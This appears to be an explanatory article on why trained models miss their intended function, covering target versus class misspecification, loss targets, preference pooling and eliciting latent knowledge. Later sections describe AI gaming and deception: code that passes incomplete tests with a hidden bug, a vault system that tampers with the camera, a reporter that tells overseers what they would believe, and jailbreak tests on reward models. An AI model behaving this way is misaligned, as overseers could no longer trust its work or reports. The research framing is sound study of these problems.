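# When a model misses its goal: limits of the model class versus a wrong training target

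## Two reasons a trained model differs from what was wanted

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by fitting the function to examples, but the result often differs from the function they wanted. Sometimes no setting of the parameters would produce the wanted function, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The remedy is a more flexible model. Sometimes the examples, or the formula that scores the fit, describe a different function from the wanted one, so even a perfect fit is wrong. For example, a model of illness fitted to medical bills needs better labels, because extra flexibility will mostly make it better at predicting bills.

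Learning theory, the mathematical study of when fitting to examples works, describes the straight-line problem precisely. The medical-bills problem is studied more in research on measurement and, in recent years, in AI alignment. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for learning.

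### Inputs, outcomes and four functions

Let X stand for the inputs to a model, such as a patient's medical record, and Y* for the outcome people care about, such as how much care the patient needs. Hospital databases record cost but not need, so developers may train on cost as the recorded outcome, Y. An example's label is its value of Y. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also uses Y* and Y, and gives other such pairs: recidivism and re-arrest, creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and supervisors' reviews.

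A loss is a rule that turns a prediction and a label into a penalty, for instance the square of the difference between them. The average penalty over the whole population of cases is the risk of a function f:

R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

where ℓ is the loss and E denotes the average. Developers never have the whole population, so training lowers the average penalty on a finite sample, the empirical risk. Y* appears nowhere in the formula.

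The last component is the model class, F, which is the set of functions an architecture can produce as its parameters vary. Capacity means how rich this set is, and developers usually raise it by adding parameters. Four functions then matter.

| Function | Definition | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| f*, the intended function | The mapping from inputs to outputs that the developers want | A change in what they want |
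| g, the training target | The function with the lowest risk, given unlimited data and capacity | Different labels, training inputs or loss |
| h, the best in class | The member of F with the lowest risk | Any of those, or a different model class |
| f̂, the trained model | The function that a training run produces | Any of those, or more data or better optimization |

Textbooks commonly write f* for the function with the lowest risk, as *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) does. The table calls that function g, and the clash of symbols can confuse a reader of the theory. The textbook notation is harmless unless the labels and the loss fail to express what people want, in which case it hides the difference between the lowest-risk function and the one people wanted.

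### Splitting the gap

At every input, the distance from the trained model to the intended function is the sum of three differences:

f̂ − f* = (f̂ − h) + (h − g) + (g − f*)

Part of f̂ − h is finite-sample error, also called estimation error. A sample doesn't match the population exactly, so the function that fits the sample best is rarely the best in the class. The rest is optimization error, which arises because the training procedure stops before it reaches the best fit to the sample. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) brought this error into the theory.

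The difference h − g is class misspecification. It arises when the training target lies outside the model class, so even the best member of the class misses it. Learning theorists measure it as the extra risk R(h) − R(g), which they call approximation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this error as the limitation that the class of functions imposes.

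The difference g − f* is target misspecification, which the standard theory does not cover. The textbook decomposition of error, found in *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) and in much older work, has terms for approximation, estimation and optimization. All three compare functions by their risk under the training loss and the recorded labels. A theorem that proves all three go to zero therefore shows that the trained model approaches g, but g may be arbitrarily far from f*. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a model can violate an important requirement of the task even with no estimation or optimization error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also treats misspecification as a separate error.

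It takes some care to say which difference a given failure belongs to. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua discuss a self-driving system that engineers train to imitate human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. A perfect imitator would roll through too, so this is target misspecification, and a larger network would only reproduce the habit more faithfully. Their other example concerns rare hazards. One model predicts routine driving on wide roads slightly better than its rival and responds far worse to hazards, yet it has the lower average loss, because hazards are rare. This looks like the same fault in the objective, but a good part of it is not. With unlimited data and capacity, a network could match human drivers on wide roads and in emergencies alike, since nothing would force it to trade one against the other. The small weight of the hazards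 does its damage because real models and real datasets have limits. (If human drivers also handle hazards badly, that part of the problem would remain.)

Under squared loss, label noise that averages to zero at every input leaves the training target unchanged, though it makes the target harder to find from a small sample. Error that varies systematically with the input moves the target, so a model can predict the recorded outcome well with no guarantee of accuracy on the true one. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) observes that researchers often assume recorded outcomes differ from true ones by random noise. Some discrepancy is probably always present. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that the variable of interest is never completely identical to the quantity that stands in for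 it, even when both are of the same kind. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how large g − f* is than whether it exists.

### A worked example

Suppose raters score how far a reading lies from normal, in either direction. The reading X is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, with 0 as normal, and the intended function is f*(x) = x². But the raters treat high readings more severely than low ones, and their labels average x² + 0.5x. Readings of 0.5 and −0.5 should both score 0.25, but on average they get 0.5 and 0, respectively.

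The developers use squared loss. The function that minimises its expected value is the average label at each input, so the training target is g(x) = x² + 0.5x. To isolate the two kinds of misspecification, we assume unlimited data and exact optimization, so the trained model is the function in the model class with the lowest expected loss.

Take first the class of straight lines, a + bx. On this interval X averages 0, X² averages 1/3, X⁴ averages 1/5 and every odd power averages 0. The best intercept is the average label, which is 1/3. The best slope is the average of X·g(X) divided by the average of X², which comes to (0.5 × 1/3) ÷ (1/3) = 0.5. So h(x) = 1/3 + 0.5x, and the distances follow:

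- From the line to the training target, the difference is 1/3 − x². Its mean square is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. This is class misspecification.
- From the training target to the intended function, the difference is 0.5x. Its mean square is 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/12, or about 0.083. This is target misspecification.
- From the line to the intended function, the difference is 1/3 + 0.5x − x². Its mean square is 31/180, or about 0.172.

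In this example, the two parts add up exactly to the total. Squaring a sum produces a cross term, here twice the average of (1/3 − x²) × 0.5x. That product contains only odd powers of x, so it averages to zero. In other problems the cross term is not zero, and the two errors can partly cancel.

If the developers switch to quadratics, a + bx + cx², the class contains the training target, x² + 0.5x, so the best model in the class is the target itself. Class misspecification falls from 0.089 to zero, but the model remains 0.083 from what the developers wanted. Cubics or a large neural network would give the same result, because the quadratics already include the lowest-risk function. If the developers had instead kept the straight line and retrained the raters so that labels averaged x², the best line would have been flat at 1/3, with an error of 0.089.

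| Mean squared distance to the intended function | Labels average x² + 0.5x | Labels average x² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.172 | 0.089 |
| Quadratic | 0.083 | 0 |

Each remedy removes about half of the error and leaves the rest unchanged. A team that tries one and sees a large improvement could easily conclude that it has found the whole problem.

A test set labelled by the same raters wouldn't correct the team's mistake either. The fitted quadratic has the lowest expected loss on those labels that any function can achieve. The intended function's expected loss is 1/12 (about 0.083) higher than the quadratic's, only slightly better than the straight line's, which is about 0.089 higher. Anyone choosing among the three by test loss would therefore reject the function they wanted. Evaluating against the available labels is common outside toy problems too. Guerdan and colleagues note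 that researchers studying human decision-making with algorithmic support typically judge accuracy against whatever "ground-truth" labels the existing data contain.

### The claim about capacity

The example suggests a general claim that greater capacity reduces class misspecification but does not change target misspecification. If a larger class contains the smaller one, the old best function is still available, so the lowest achievable risk cannot be higher. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes this as approximation error falling monotonically as the class grows. It also warns that estimation error may rise, because limited data make the best member of a larger class harder to find. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) adds that more data bring that error back down.

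Large neural networks have weakened the warning but not removed it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that many modern models fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which classical theory did not predict. Jiao and colleagues describe one explanation, that the size of the weights limits the estimation error more than their number does. Such analyses can give meaningful guarantees for networks with more parameters than training examples.

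Changing the model class doesn't affect target misspecification, almost by definition, because the training target is the best of all functions under the training objective, whether or not the class contains it. In practice, though, shrinking one component of the gap may not narrow the total, since errors can cancel. The training target may well also change as developers scale up, for example when another trained model supplies the labels.

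People often make the stronger claim that if enough capacity eliminates class misspecification, then the training target is the only remaining concern for sufficiently capable models, and alignment is a matter of choosing the right data and loss. That conclusion also requires that finite-sample and optimization error become negligible, and that somebody can find data and a loss whose training target is the intended function.

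### What hard optimization does to a small gap

An average error of 0.083 may be tolerable in a model that only makes predictions, but it can be a bigger problem when someone searches for the input that the model scores best. With the fitted quadratic, a search for the most normal reading ends at x = −0.25, when the right answer is 0. This mistake is small because the inputs are confined to a short interval and the labels are only moderately wrong, but neither condition holds in general.

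The danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's remark in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and study what happens when one keeps only the options with the highest measured scores. When both parts follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining options fades, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the goal itself keeps rising in this setting, provided that it varies more than the discrepancy does, and they call this case benign. When the discrepancy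 has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, the top scorers are mostly options with a huge discrepancy, and further selection becomes useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in such cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, which most fields would consider excellent, it is safe to keep the top 49 per cent but no fewer. Keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

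The capacity claim leaves out that incomplete tests do more harm as a model becomes more skilled. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model asked to optimize a piece of code. A strong model may produce a sophisticated program that passes every supplied test and runs very fast but has a subtle bug on an input that nobody tested. A weaker model might never have found that program, even though the tests were just as incomplete.

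## Work out which function the training asks for

A perfect model computes the training target, so developers should find out what the target is before they blame a model for missing the intended function. They can usually derive it on paper. They fix the loss, the labels and the distribution of the training data, and then suppose that capacity is unlimited. The output at one input then places no constraint on the output at any other, and minimising the risk breaks up into a separate small problem for each input x:

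g(x) = the value a that minimises E[ℓ(Y, a) | X = x]

The vertical bar means that the average runs only over cases with that input.

### Common losses and their targets

If a model outputs a at input x, its expected squared loss is the variance of the labels at x plus (E[Y | X = x] − a)². The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best output is the average label at x, or conditional mean.

Under absolute loss, |Y − a|, raising a slightly increases the penalty for every label below a and reduces it by the same amount for every label above. The two effects cancel when half the labels lie on each side, so the target is the conditional median. Quantile loss penalizes each unit of error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high, so the effects cancel when a fraction τ of the labels lie below a. With τ = 0.9, the penalty per unit of error is nine times as large for under-prediction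 as for over-prediction, and the target is the conditional 90th percentile.

For a model that outputs probabilities, log loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a yes-or-no outcome has true probability p of being yes and the model predicts q, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = p, the only point where its slope is zero. With more than two outcomes, the target is still the true conditional distribution, because the expected loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which is zero only when they match.

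Training a language model minimises its log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. The target is therefore the conditional distribution of next tokens in the training corpus. If 30 per cent of the passages with a certain opening then give a false date, a model that matches the target exactly assigns false dates a probability of 0.3 after that opening.

Reward models learn from comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. The model r gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns a difference in scores into the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′:

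P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The Bradley–Terry loss is log loss on σ(r(y) − r(y′)), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, so the penalty is −log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) when the annotator prefers y. For a single pair, the average log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, the share of annotators who prefer y. The difference in scores is then log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that an annotator prefers y.

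| Loss | Penalty | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | (Y − a)² | Conditional mean |
| Absolute | \|Y − a\| | Conditional median |
| Quantile | τ per unit too low, 1 − τ per unit too high | Conditional τ-quantile |
| Log | −log of the probability given to the outcome | Conditional distribution |
| Next-token | Log loss on each token | The corpus's distribution of next tokens |
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(winner's score − loser's score) | Score differences equal to the log-odds of preference, if one set of scores can match every pair |

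### The loss alone can change a ranking

Suppose a hospital wants to rank two patients by next year's cost. Patient A has an 80 per cent chance of costing $1,000 and a 20 per cent chance of costing $40,000. Patient B will cost $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, with equal probability. A perfect model would make these predictions.

| Loss | Patient A | Patient B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $8,800 | $4,000 | A |
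| Absolute | $1,000 | $4,000 | B |
| Quantile, τ = 0.9 | $40,000 | $5,000 | A |
| Huber, threshold $5,000 | $2,250 | $4,000 | B |
| Squared, on the logarithm of cost | $2,091 | $3,915 | B |

Huber loss squares small errors and penalises large ones in proportion to their size. Developers often choose it, or take logarithms, to stop a few huge bills from dominating the fit. In this case, either choice also reverses the ranking. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats the value that minimises expected Huber loss as a separate summary of a distribution, with the mean and median as its extreme cases.

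Whether A or B should rank first depends on the purpose. A budget needs the mean, while the median describes a typical year. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) observes that it is rarely obvious which summary a forecaster should report, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that whoever commissions forecasts should name the summary or the loss in advance. The 2009 paper also warns about absolute percentage error, which businesses commonly use and which is minimized by an unusual kind of median that tends to lie far below the ordinary mean and median.

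Changing the loss doesn't always change the target. All Bregman losses, a large family that includes squared loss, have the mean as their target. But no loss on a single prediction has conditional value-at-risk as its target. Banks use conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average of the worst outcomes, to measure risk.

The derivation shows where a target can go wrong:

- The data may record something other than the outcome people care about, as when cost stands in for the need for care.
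- The people who supply the labels may have a slant, like the raters who scored high readings too severely.
- The loss may extract the wrong summary of the labels.
- The data may give some cases too much or too little weight.

### When the weighting of cases matters

Changing how often each input appears multiplies the expected loss at that input by a positive number, which doesn't change the prediction that minimizes it. If the model class contains the training target, reweighting therefore leaves the optimum unchanged wherever there are data.

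In the earlier example, the labels averaged x² + 0.5x and the readings ran from −1 to 1. Suppose the developers collect readings only from 0 to 1. The best quadratic is still x² + 0.5x, but the best straight line changes from 1/3 + 0.5x to −1/6 + 1.5x. At a reading of −1 the new line predicts about −1.67, although the labels there average 0.5. (The quadratic is right below zero only because the class is so small. A flexible network that has seen no low readings could output almost anything there.)

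The usual correction is importance weighting, which *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) traces to Shimodaira's 2000 proposal. Each training case gets a weight equal to its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training. When the class is too small, an unweighted fit approaches the member closest to the training distribution, which *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes can be drastically different from the best model. When the class is large enough, weights can do harm, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that the unweighted fit needs fewer examples than the weighted one for a broad set of problems.

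All of this assumes that inclusion in the data depends on the inputs and not on the outcome. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) states this condition for medical data. If patients with high bills drop out of the records more often than similar patients with low bills, the average label at each input changes, and so does the training target, whichever model class is used.

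### Pooled preferences

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually pool the comparisons of many annotators and fit one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when those annotators differ. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The resulting assistant seldom mentions the grant, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the rest.

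Their main theorem shows that, with unlimited data and capacity and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers the answer to another one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, so each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

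Borda count and average utility can rank answers differently. The next table uses an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, with three answers and three groups of annotators. Each annotator always picks the answer they value more.

| | Answer J | Answer K | Answer L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
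| Average win rate against the other two | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score, with L at 0 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

J has by far the highest average utility and beats each rival by 60 to 40, but K gets the highest score because it beats L by 90 to 10. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each answer as tying with itself, so their Borda counts are 0.57 for J, 0.60 for K and 0.33 for L.) The fitted scores imply that 54 per cent of annotators prefer K to J, but only 40 per cent do. Borda count can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known defects.

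No set of scores can match these votes. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that if 60 per cent prefer J to K and 90 per cent prefer K to L, then 93 per cent prefer J to L, but only 60 per cent do. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), one set of scores can match every pair if and only if each answer can be given a positive number so that the ratio of wins to losses between any two answers equals the ratio of their numbers. When the votes don't fit this pattern, even a reward model of unlimited size can't match every pair, because it gives each answer a single score.

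The compromise depends on which answers people compare, just as a fitted straight line depends on where the readings lie. If L is removed, J comes first. J also ranks above K if two paraphrases of K are added to the original three answers and annotators split evenly between the versions, because J's average win rate stays at 0.60 while K's falls to 0.575. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same dependence, even with infinite data, in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but it requires first choosing how to measure similarity.

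Processing the labels can also change the target. Many developers replace the split of votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different voting rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairwise contests they win and would put J first. A small model class adds a separate problem. If the reward is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted reward can score an answer below one that every annotator likes less. This never happens when the scores are unrestricted.

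Borda count is a fault only if the developers intend something else. It favours answers that most people find acceptable, and some developers may want that. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that Borda count and average utility rank answers identically when the variation between annotators is independent across answers and has the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Variation from ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, but variation from differences in income or values probably does not.

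They also ran an experiment with Llama 2, a 2023 language model, on comparisons judged by two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to draw out harmful answers. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 25 per cent for a model trained on both sets of labels. They then trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by a very low quantile of that distribution cut the rate to 13 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

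### What it takes to recover average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that single comparisons do not contain enough information to learn average utility. Suppose half the annotators value an answer at 3 and the other half at −1, for an average of 1, while everyone values its rival at 0. In a second population, the two halves value the answer at 1 and −3, for an average of −1, and the rival is still at 0. Both populations split their votes evenly, so no algorithm can distinguish them from these comparisons, whatever the model's capacity or the number of annotators.

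A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), measures how much average utility can be lost. It treats each person's choices as random, with probabilities given by their own Bradley–Terry model. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how closely choices follow them. At β = 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. Even then, if each person makes one comparison, every method has some population on which it achieves at most about 40 per cent of the best possible average utility. For large β, the worst case for a single pooled reward is at least twice as bad as for the best available method, Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of scoring answers, that method looks for the mixture of answers that does best against any rival mixture, which in the example would be J alone. These are worst cases, and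 the losses may be much smaller in real populations.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains that the bias arises because people with strong preferences lose influence. Suppose 70 per cent of users value an option at 1, the rest value it at −10, and everyone values the default at 0. The option's average value is −2.3, but under Bradley–Terry choice it wins about 51 per cent of votes against the default, so the pooled reward favours it.

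Their remedy is a different loss, which counts only whether the model picks the winner of each comparison. Its target ranks any two answers in the same order as average utility does, provided individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with artificial personas modelled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. A model trained with this loss follows the majority, so it would put J first in the three-answer example but would still choose the option that 30 per cent of users strongly dislike.

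The other solution is to collect different data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that squared loss on utility ratings targets average utility, although in practice people must rate on a common scale. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, keep the comparisons but repeat them with the same person and task. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. They assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they said. Current datasets may also contain few repetitions. Aiyer and Shao cite a release of votes from LM Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

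## Check whether the inputs determine the intended function

A training target is a function of the model's inputs, so a model can match the intended output only if those inputs determine that output. Often the intended output also depends on information the model doesn't receive. In the college-admissions example, the value of mentioning the Pell Grant depended on the user's income, which was not among the reward model's inputs.

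This problem is easy to confuse with one where the model has the information it needs but the people who label its training data do not. Giving the model more inputs fixes the first problem but can make the second worse.

### When the model lacks the information

Suppose a model must predict a fair coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, from inputs unrelated to the toss. Under squared loss, the training target is the average outcome given the inputs, which is always 0.5. Predicting 0.5 always misses by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. A horizontal line achieves this error, and a network with a trillion parameters can't improve on it. Neither can a universal approximator, a model class that can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, because the outcome is not a function of the inputs.

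If we add one input, a signal that matches the coin 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction becomes 0.9 after a heads signal and 0.1 after a tails signal. It is off by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and by 0.9 in the tenth, so the mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A second signal of the same accuracy, with independent mistakes, reduces the error to about 0.055. Adding a copy of the first signal, or anything else computed from it, leaves the error at 0.09.

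The data processing inequality expresses this last fact in general form. Let T(X) be anything computed from X. A prediction based on T(X) is also a prediction based on X, made in two steps, so the best predictor that uses T(X) cannot beat the best one that uses X. In the language of information theory,

I(T(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the average amount by which the input reduces uncertainty about Y. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and the 90 per cent signal removes about 0.53 bits of it. Under log loss, the lowest achievable loss equals the uncertainty that remains, here about 0.47 bits.

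Processing the inputs can still help a real model. Decrypting a message before training adds no information, but it can let a model of limited size use the information already there. This improves results by reducing class misspecification, finite-sample error or optimization error, without changing the minimum error achievable from the inputs.

In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) looked for this floor in trained models. They define ρ as the share of the information about the outcome that survives a change to the inputs. Replacing a view of the coin with the 90 per cent signal gives ρ ≈ 0.53. Earlier formulas treated degraded data as a smaller quantity of good data, which implies that collecting more would make up for the damage. Han and colleagues add a term that grows as ρ falls and doesn't shrink with more data or a larger model. In their experiments on text, images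 and speech, reversible re-encodings left the scaling curves almost unchanged, while lossy ones made the improvement level off early. The text results are harder to interpret because the lossy step merged some tokens, which also made the next token easier to predict.

An irreversible change does not always lose relevant information, contrary to Han and colleagues' claim. In the earlier example, where f*(x) = x², deleting the sign of each reading is irreversible but removes nothing needed to compute the intended function.

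When the coin is hidden, the labels and the loss are both correct. The trouble is that every function the model can produce ignores the coin, so missing inputs belong with the limits of the model class. But extra parameters only add more functions of the same inputs. The claim that greater capacity reduces class misspecification therefore covers only the distance to the best function of those inputs, and the error of 0.25 lies beyond it. (In a scaling law, such error becomes part of the irreducible loss.)

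The best available answer also depends on how often each hidden circumstance occurs. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time in deployment, 0.5 is no longer the best prediction, even though the inputs look the same. Importance weights based on the inputs can't correct for this change.

Sometimes the developers already have the missing information. A chatbot user who writes "that didn't work" may need different replies depending on the earlier messages. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses reward models for settings like this, where the user's goal is hidden and shows only through noisy observations. A reward model that reads only the latest observation must give the same score to two histories that end with the same observation, even when they deserve different scores. Zolnouri and Cayci instead use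 the whole history to estimate the probability of each hidden state, and base the reward on those probabilities. Their bound on the error has one part that shrinks as annotators make more comparisons and another that comes from mistakes in estimating the hidden state, which more comparisons don't reduce.

Developers can test for missing inputs by looking for cases with the same inputs but different correct outputs. Across all pairs of cases with the same inputs, half the average squared difference between outputs estimates the lowest mean squared error that any function of those inputs can reach. For example, if the correct output is a hidden coin flip coded as 0 or 1, the outputs in a pair differ half the time, so the estimate is half of 0.5, or 0.25. Exact matches are rare in real data, and using pairs that match only roughly tends to make the estimate too high. Careless labelling also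 makes outputs differ, but developers can measure that separately by having people label the same case twice.

### When the labeller lacks the information

If the model now sees the coin, while the labeller sees only the 90 per cent signal and records what it shows, the outcome depends on whether the model also sees the signal.

| Model's inputs | Labels record | Lowest squared error on the labels | Squared error on the coin |
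|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The coin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The signal | The coin | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The coin | The signal | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The coin and the signal | The signal | 0 | 0.10 |

If the model's only input is the coin, it cannot predict the labeller's mistakes. It outputs 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, and rounding those numbers gives the correct result every time. If the signal is also an input, the model can predict exactly when the labeller will be wrong, so it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and gets the coin wrong in one case out of ten. Adding the signal eliminates the squared error against the labels, which is the error developers can measure, but makes the squared error against the coin ten times as large.

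This is target misspecification. The labels record what the labeller believes, so a better model predicts the labeller's mistakes more accurately. The remedy is to show the labeller the coin. In medicine and criminal justice, the recorded outcome can be wrong even when nobody misjudges what they see.

Real tasks may require more than better observations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the discovery of Neptune with a drone's sensors. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle confirmed it by looking through a telescope. The drone sends its camera images and LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone's AI receives but can't interpret the LiDAR points, so help with interpretation would be more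 useful than another sensor.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that its labellers cannot check. Their example is an AI system that controls the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if a proposed sequence of actions is carried out. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they will like. Some of those actions may keep the diamond safe, but others may replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

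To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Labellers would train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, in the hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

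Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. Where people judge correctly, the two give identical answers and have identical loss. This is underspecification, in which many functions fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator fits better because it copies the mistake.

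Extra cameras might prevent many mistakes, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan could defeat any given set of cameras, and developers would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system. They look for a training method that works in every case they can think of, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample.

Several of the proposals try to obtain better labels. A trusted person could devise ways to fool other people and then label the results. Someone who exploits one of a hundred software flaws knows which one it was, while an observer may never think to check it. A reporter that imitates the observer would not fit these labels. But a reporter that checked all hundred flaws would also fit them, and it would still miss tampering that relied on physics unknown to humans.

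AI assistants could help labellers understand more. But even if the assistants are honest, a model trained by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than it takes to explain them to people. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second could take so much more computation that labellers could not practically learn some of what the predictor knows.

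A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and then people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones.

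Their other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a full model of human reasoning | With a very large predictor, translation can be more complex than the model of human reasoning |
| Computation time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | If the training questions are easy for people, simulating people is cheap |
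| Reliance on late stages of the prediction | The simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe can become clear before what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsensically with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it | A simulator can learn to appear consistent |

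For the third penalty, they imagine a robber who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, the reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early may give that as its answer before the robber has decided.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty on computation time was still promising if the training questions could be made hard enough. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

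Friedl and colleagues have since proved part of the argument. Their first theorem covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, like the labeller whose signal the model can see. In that case, every agent that performs optimally under all changes in its environment simulates the evaluator. Their second theorem covers an evaluator who gives flawless feedback during training but would err elsewhere. A training method that has no preference among optimal agents may still produce the simulator. The paper's title is stronger than this result, which rules out a guarantee for methods that judge behaviour alone. It doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal computation, or the possibility that training naturally tends to find the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model share the same concepts, so they don't address ontology identification.

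### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system to score highly on a reward model. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied cases where the system sees everything but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the reverse case, where the learning algorithm lacked information that the annotators had.

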